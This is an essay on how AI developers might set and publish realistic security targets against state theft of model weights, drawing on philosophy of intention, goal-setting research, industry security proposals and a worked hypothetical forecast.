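*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) illustrates the problem with a smoker who decides to quit, knowing that most ex-smokers need several attempts, often eight to ten, and that she has no special advantage over them. If she believes she will never smoke again, her belief goes against her evidence. If she doesn't believe it, her decision hardly seems serious. She can't sincerely tell her family that she has stopped, and she has little reason to move her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section.

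The American philosopher Michael Bratman offers one answer. He denies that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, and he separates intending an outcome from merely aiming at it. In his best-known example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both makes sense because it improves his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit each one, because he knows that the two intentions can't both succeed. Bratman concludes that the man aims at each target without intending to hit it.

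Intentions have to meet this stricter standard because people build further plans on them. A security team that is nearly certain of theft can aim to keep the weights safe, just as the player aims at each target, and what it intends is the work: a cap on outgoing data by June, say. Other departments can make plans that depend on the cap. Nobody should make plans that depend on the weights staying safe, and a government that counts on a lead over China because a developer is aiming to prevent theft has made that mistake. (At 70% the team may have no settled belief either way. Bratman's view would then let it intend to keep the weights safe, but it would still need a plan for failure.)

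Marušić thinks that a serious decision does require belief. In his view, the smoker may believe she will quit, despite the statistics, if quitting is up to her and it is rational for her to decide to quit. For her, whether she will quit is a question about what to do, and she answers it by deciding. Her doctor can only predict, and should go by the statistics.

This can't justify a belief that the weights will stay safe, because that also depends on the thief, but it applies much better to the security work itself. Suppose that two-thirds of a company's past security projects finished late. On Marušić's view, leaders who decide to install a cap by June should believe that they will do it, rather than treat their own record like a weather forecast. He is also suspicious of people who promise only to try, and he explains in an interview with 3:16 AM, *evidence agency and bad faith*, why he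 thinks such promises are in bad faith. A developer can honestly promise no more than to try to stop a state from stealing its weights. But it could simply require a second employee to approve access to them, so promising only to *try* to do that gives it an excuse not to.

Many philosophers would reply that the leaders should believe what the record supports and plan for a delay. A company can avoid much of this dispute by having the project's manager say "we will have it by June" and act accordingly, while someone with no stake in the project estimates the odds of finishing by then. Outsiders should rely on that estimate rather than the manager's statement.

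People who try seriously at the start may still give up later. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often abandon a difficult goal because they lose confidence that more effort will work, rather than because their willpower fails. Each rejection hurts an aspiring novelist, but it is also evidence that she won't succeed. Most successful novelists were rejected many times, but so were far more people who never succeeded. Morton and Paul think someone committed to a goal can reasonably demand more evidence than an impartial observer would before losing confidence. But some persistence rests on delusional optimism, and people in severe poverty may do better to respond quickly to bad news because they can't afford a long failure.

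Security teams usually get bad news from failed tests. If hired attackers get past a new control in a week, the team can reasonably repair it and test again before deciding that the approach is hopeless. After five such failures, it should probably change the approach. A company with only a few months to protect a new model can't spend all of them on one favourite idea.

Morton and Paul also describe "sour grapes", in which somebody who has lost hope of reaching a goal decides that it was never worth much. Their example is a doctoral student who begins to doubt the value of scholarship after harsh comments on her own work. A developer should be suspicious if, shortly after a bad security review, its leaders decide that the weights aren't very valuable. Their arguments may be good, but the leaders should ask whether they would have accepted them before the review.

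### How hard should a target be?

A developer can base its targets on what safety would require or on what its staff could achieve with great effort. Anthropic's old policy took the first approach. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, came to prefer the second after watching how the company responded to different targets.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's promise to make its models hard to jailbreak for people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Keeping that promise took much more than a good filter. Engineers had to build the filter into the systems that serve customers and keep it fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filter. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the work got done because everybody knew the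 goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anyone who got in the way would have to explain why. He isn't sure the result justified the effort, but he doubts the company would have achieved it without the promise.

Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 security standard was either unambitious or too ambitious to achieve, depending on who read it. The targets for later models weren't close to achievable. He fears that people who think a requirement is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

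Research on goals supports part of this. In 2002 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of studies, which covered more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. People with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best, by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the meta-analysis. Difficult goals also produced better results than easy ones, by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations. In the middle of those ranges, the average person with a difficult goal does better than nearly three-quarters of the comparison group. Performance stopped improving when people reached the limits of their ability, and could fall when they lost commitment to the goal.

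That last finding is close to Karnofsky's experience with the targets for later models. But in many of these experiments, only about a tenth of people could reach a difficult goal, so people can work harder for a target that is achievable but that they will probably miss. This is encouraging for a team that expects theft. Karnofsky's evidence is a reason to avoid targets that staff think are impossible, but not a reason to choose easy ones.

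Locke and Latham also found that goals work best when people can see their progress. "No state steals the weights" is a poor goal by this standard, because a team that fails may never find out. "An outside team can't copy a test file in three months" is much better. When people don't yet know how to do a complex task, aiming to find methods tends to work better than aiming for a result. A team that has never isolated a research cluster could aim to find three ways to cut the cluster's outgoing data tenfold before it promises a particular cap.

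Most of this research is about people doing fairly short tasks, often alone, so it can't be used to predict how a company will behave over two years. Goals can also tempt people to cheat. In a 2004 experiment by the business researcher Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, people who had missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had missed it narrowly. A developer that grades its own progress on security should expect the same temptation.

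### Publishing the gap

The obvious objection to reachable targets is that the people who must meet them also decide what is reachable. Suppose a state's attack on a developer would succeed 80% of the time, and safety requires lowering that to 20%. Every six months the developer picks a target it is sure to meet, and meeting each one lowers the rate by five percentage points. After two years it has met all four targets, and anyone who sees only the list will think its security is going very well, but the attack would still succeed 60% of the time.

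The remedy is to publish the gap next to the target. The developer in this example would announce that it had met its fourth target, that it was still 40 points short, and that at this pace it would need another four years. The old kind of target, derived from what safety requires, then becomes useful again for measuring the gap. Anthropic publishes its own goals and says that the industry should protect the most capable models at SL4, but it doesn't say how far its own defences are from SL4. A developer that fears such a figure would help attackers could publish a rough one and give the details to an auditor.

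A company's record of meeting and missing its security targets is also informative. If it gives itself a 60% chance of meeting each of eight independent targets, its chance of meeting all eight is 0.6^8, or less than 2%. A company that always meets its targets is therefore either underestimating its abilities or setting easier targets than it admits.

Karnofsky concedes that a policy can make a company publish a plan but can't ensure that the plan is good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' plans and shame the weaker ones. They can't compare the plans well unless the companies state their gaps in the same terms, such as RAND's levels.

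### Work that takes the danger for granted

Several projects accept that states could steal today's weights and try to change that. Brundage's plan would leave most ideas about training unprotected, because they leak so easily that he suspects protecting most of them would cost too much. A rival also needs computing hardware to benefit from them, and governments can control hardware more easily than conversation. He would reserve the most expensive protection for the weights of the few models that need it.

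In his "deep vault" for those models, the weights couldn't leave the data centre without several people's approval. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only approved kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything else would set off a review. Guards would watch anyone who came near the chips. The developer could trade convenience for security according to how sensitive a model was.

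Brundage wants to spread the cost of security, since no company can afford to invent all of it alone. Countries with good controls on nuclear weapons have helped others secure theirs, because almost nobody gains when a weapon is poorly guarded. His two priorities for investment are confidential computing and a public library of secure designs, with worked examples of how to let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Companies differ, but they often use the same chips and some of the same software, so a smaller developer could start from an example instead of from nothing. He points out that security can also become more convenient with practice, as it did when single sign-on replaced many separate passwords.

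The plan is an essay with no budget or staff, and so far it has produced only an argument. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* was still asking for shared tools and reference designs of this sort.

The SL5 task force has people working to a deadline. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk that the field was "probably about three years late, but it's not over yet". Much of the talk was about why developers can't just copy a government's methods. Many of their engineers aren't US citizens, and official clearances take too long. Strict rules about who may know what would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert, and there isn't time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. The task force therefore has to find other controls to make up for these weaknesses. She thinks the best hope is radically simpler systems, because each extra component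 gives an attacker another way in.

A draft standard for SL5 now gives developers specific requirements to build to and auditors a basis for checking their work. No developer is known to have met it, and Anthropic's trials of isolated networks are the closest thing to a practical test.

Secure hardware has advanced most where customers want it. Confidential computing hides the weights while they are in use and proves which program is running inside the sealed-off hardware. The owner can withhold the decryption key for the weights unless that program is the approved one.

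According to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring this feature to the systems that answer customers' requests, and so are Amazon and Anthropic. Banks, hospitals and governments have a reason of their own to want it, because it can also keep their data from the AI company's staff. Even a developer that had given up on stopping spies would still have customers asking for it. That is an advantage over most security measures, which only slow a company down.

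The same paper warns of a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in everyday use. Chipmakers have no common format for their proofs. Most of the work covers finished models, although training involves equally sensitive files, including unfinished copies of the weights. The tamper-proof module for weights is even further from everyday use.

### Pressure that doesn't depend on mood

Morton and Paul cite an experiment that suggests how rules can help people who lack confidence. Men usually do better than women on a test of spatial reasoning, but Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker found that the difference nearly disappeared when everyone had to answer every question. People who doubted themselves could no longer skip the hard questions, so their doubts mattered less. Requiring a security team to install a control might likewise make its doubts about stopping a state matter less.

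The newest source of such pressure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (for its AI division, xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The accord calls for four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

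The companies have since accepted dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

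None of this clearly covers the theft of weights. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes controls that monitor what models can do, including the risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and whether they are aligned. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other people's systems. The summary doesn't mention protecting models from thieves. A company could apparently satisfy all four layers while a foreign intelligence service copied its best model.

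The accord is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that President Trump called it "morally binding". It is unclear who will make sure that the auditors are competent, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*, though her firm sells such audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them. The problem is particularly bad for weights. *AI Security Priorities* ranks methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance among the things the field still has to develop, so an auditor who wanted to test a developer against state attackers would have no agreed procedure.

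Still, the companies could use the accord for this purpose. They are writing the minimum standards now and are free to include the weights. Even one page would help if it named the strongest attacker a company's defences have been tested against, the cap on outgoing data and the date of the next test. The government's AI task force offers two more opportunities. It plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and a theft of weights ought to count as a breach. Its chair may also let the industry set up a body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until about February 12 to settle its approach.

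Governments can offer rewards for good security too. Thiergart suggests offering data centres cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, if they reach a certain security level. Developers are short of both power and buildings, so even one that believes theft is inevitable would have a reason to qualify.

### A forecast of 70%, on one page

A hypothetical developer that saw a 70% chance of a state stealing its weights within two years might write the following at the end of 2026.

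| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Forecast | A state copies the weights of our best model by the end of 2028: 70% if we carry on as we are, 49% if we meet both targets |
| Spending | $600 million over the two years. Managers may move money between projects, but may not cut the total because of bad news alone |
| First target | By June 30, 2027, hardware limits all data leaving the cluster with our unreleased model to 1 megabit a second, and staff catch a planted leak within a week. Chance of meeting it: 60% |
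| Second target | By December 31, 2027, only 10 people can reach the weights directly, instead of 200, and each needs a colleague's approval. Chance of meeting it: 75% |
| What would change our mind | Three skilled outside teams try, separately, to copy a dummy file from behind the new controls. All three succeed, or all three fail |

The developer bases its forecast on three routes to the weights. It guesses that a serious attempt would succeed over the network 60% of the time, through an employee 40% of the time, and through stolen or altered hardware one time in six. If the routes are independent and the thief tries them all, the chance that every route fails is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/6, or 20%, so the attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The developer thinks there are seven chances in eight that a state will make such an attempt, which brings the forecast of theft to 70%. It expects that meeting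 the first target would halve the network figure to 30%, and that meeting the second would cut the employee figure to 25%. Meeting both would lower the forecast to 49%.

The first target includes detecting a leak because the cap alone isn't enough. Copying 3 terabytes of weights at 1 megabit a second would take about 278 days, but a thief who compressed them sixteenfold would need only about 17 days. A week is therefore a sensible time limit for detecting the leak.

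The developer may also miss its targets. It has a 45% chance of meeting both, a 15% chance of meeting only the first, a 30% chance of meeting only the second, and a 10% chance of meeting neither. Weighting the forecast by these chances gives 57%, which is the number the developer should give a government that wants to know whether the weights will be safe. Its managers can still sincerely tell their staff that they are going to meet both targets.

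The programme should therefore lower the chance of theft by about 13 percentage points, though the developer still expects to lose its weights. It costs $600 million, which is worth spending if a theft would do more than about $4.7 billion of harm to the developer and everyone else combined.

The developer asks for three test attacks because one would prove little. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its new controls work. An attack succeeds 56% of the time if the controls work as planned, and 80% of the time if they are useless. One successful attack should lower the developer's confidence in the controls only from 50% to 41%. Three successful attacks should lower it to 26%, and three failed attacks should raise it to 91%. The testers can't bribe anybody, so the developer lends them an ordinary employee's account. It also asks the government to help find testers who are good enough.

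The developer writes down in advance what it will do after each result. If all three teams fail, the developer lowers its forecast and starts work on the hardware route. If all three succeed, it moves the money into isolated networks and doesn't train a more capable model until a new team has tried and failed. It gives the page to its auditor and its board committee, so somebody outside the security team can check on June 30 whether the cap exists.
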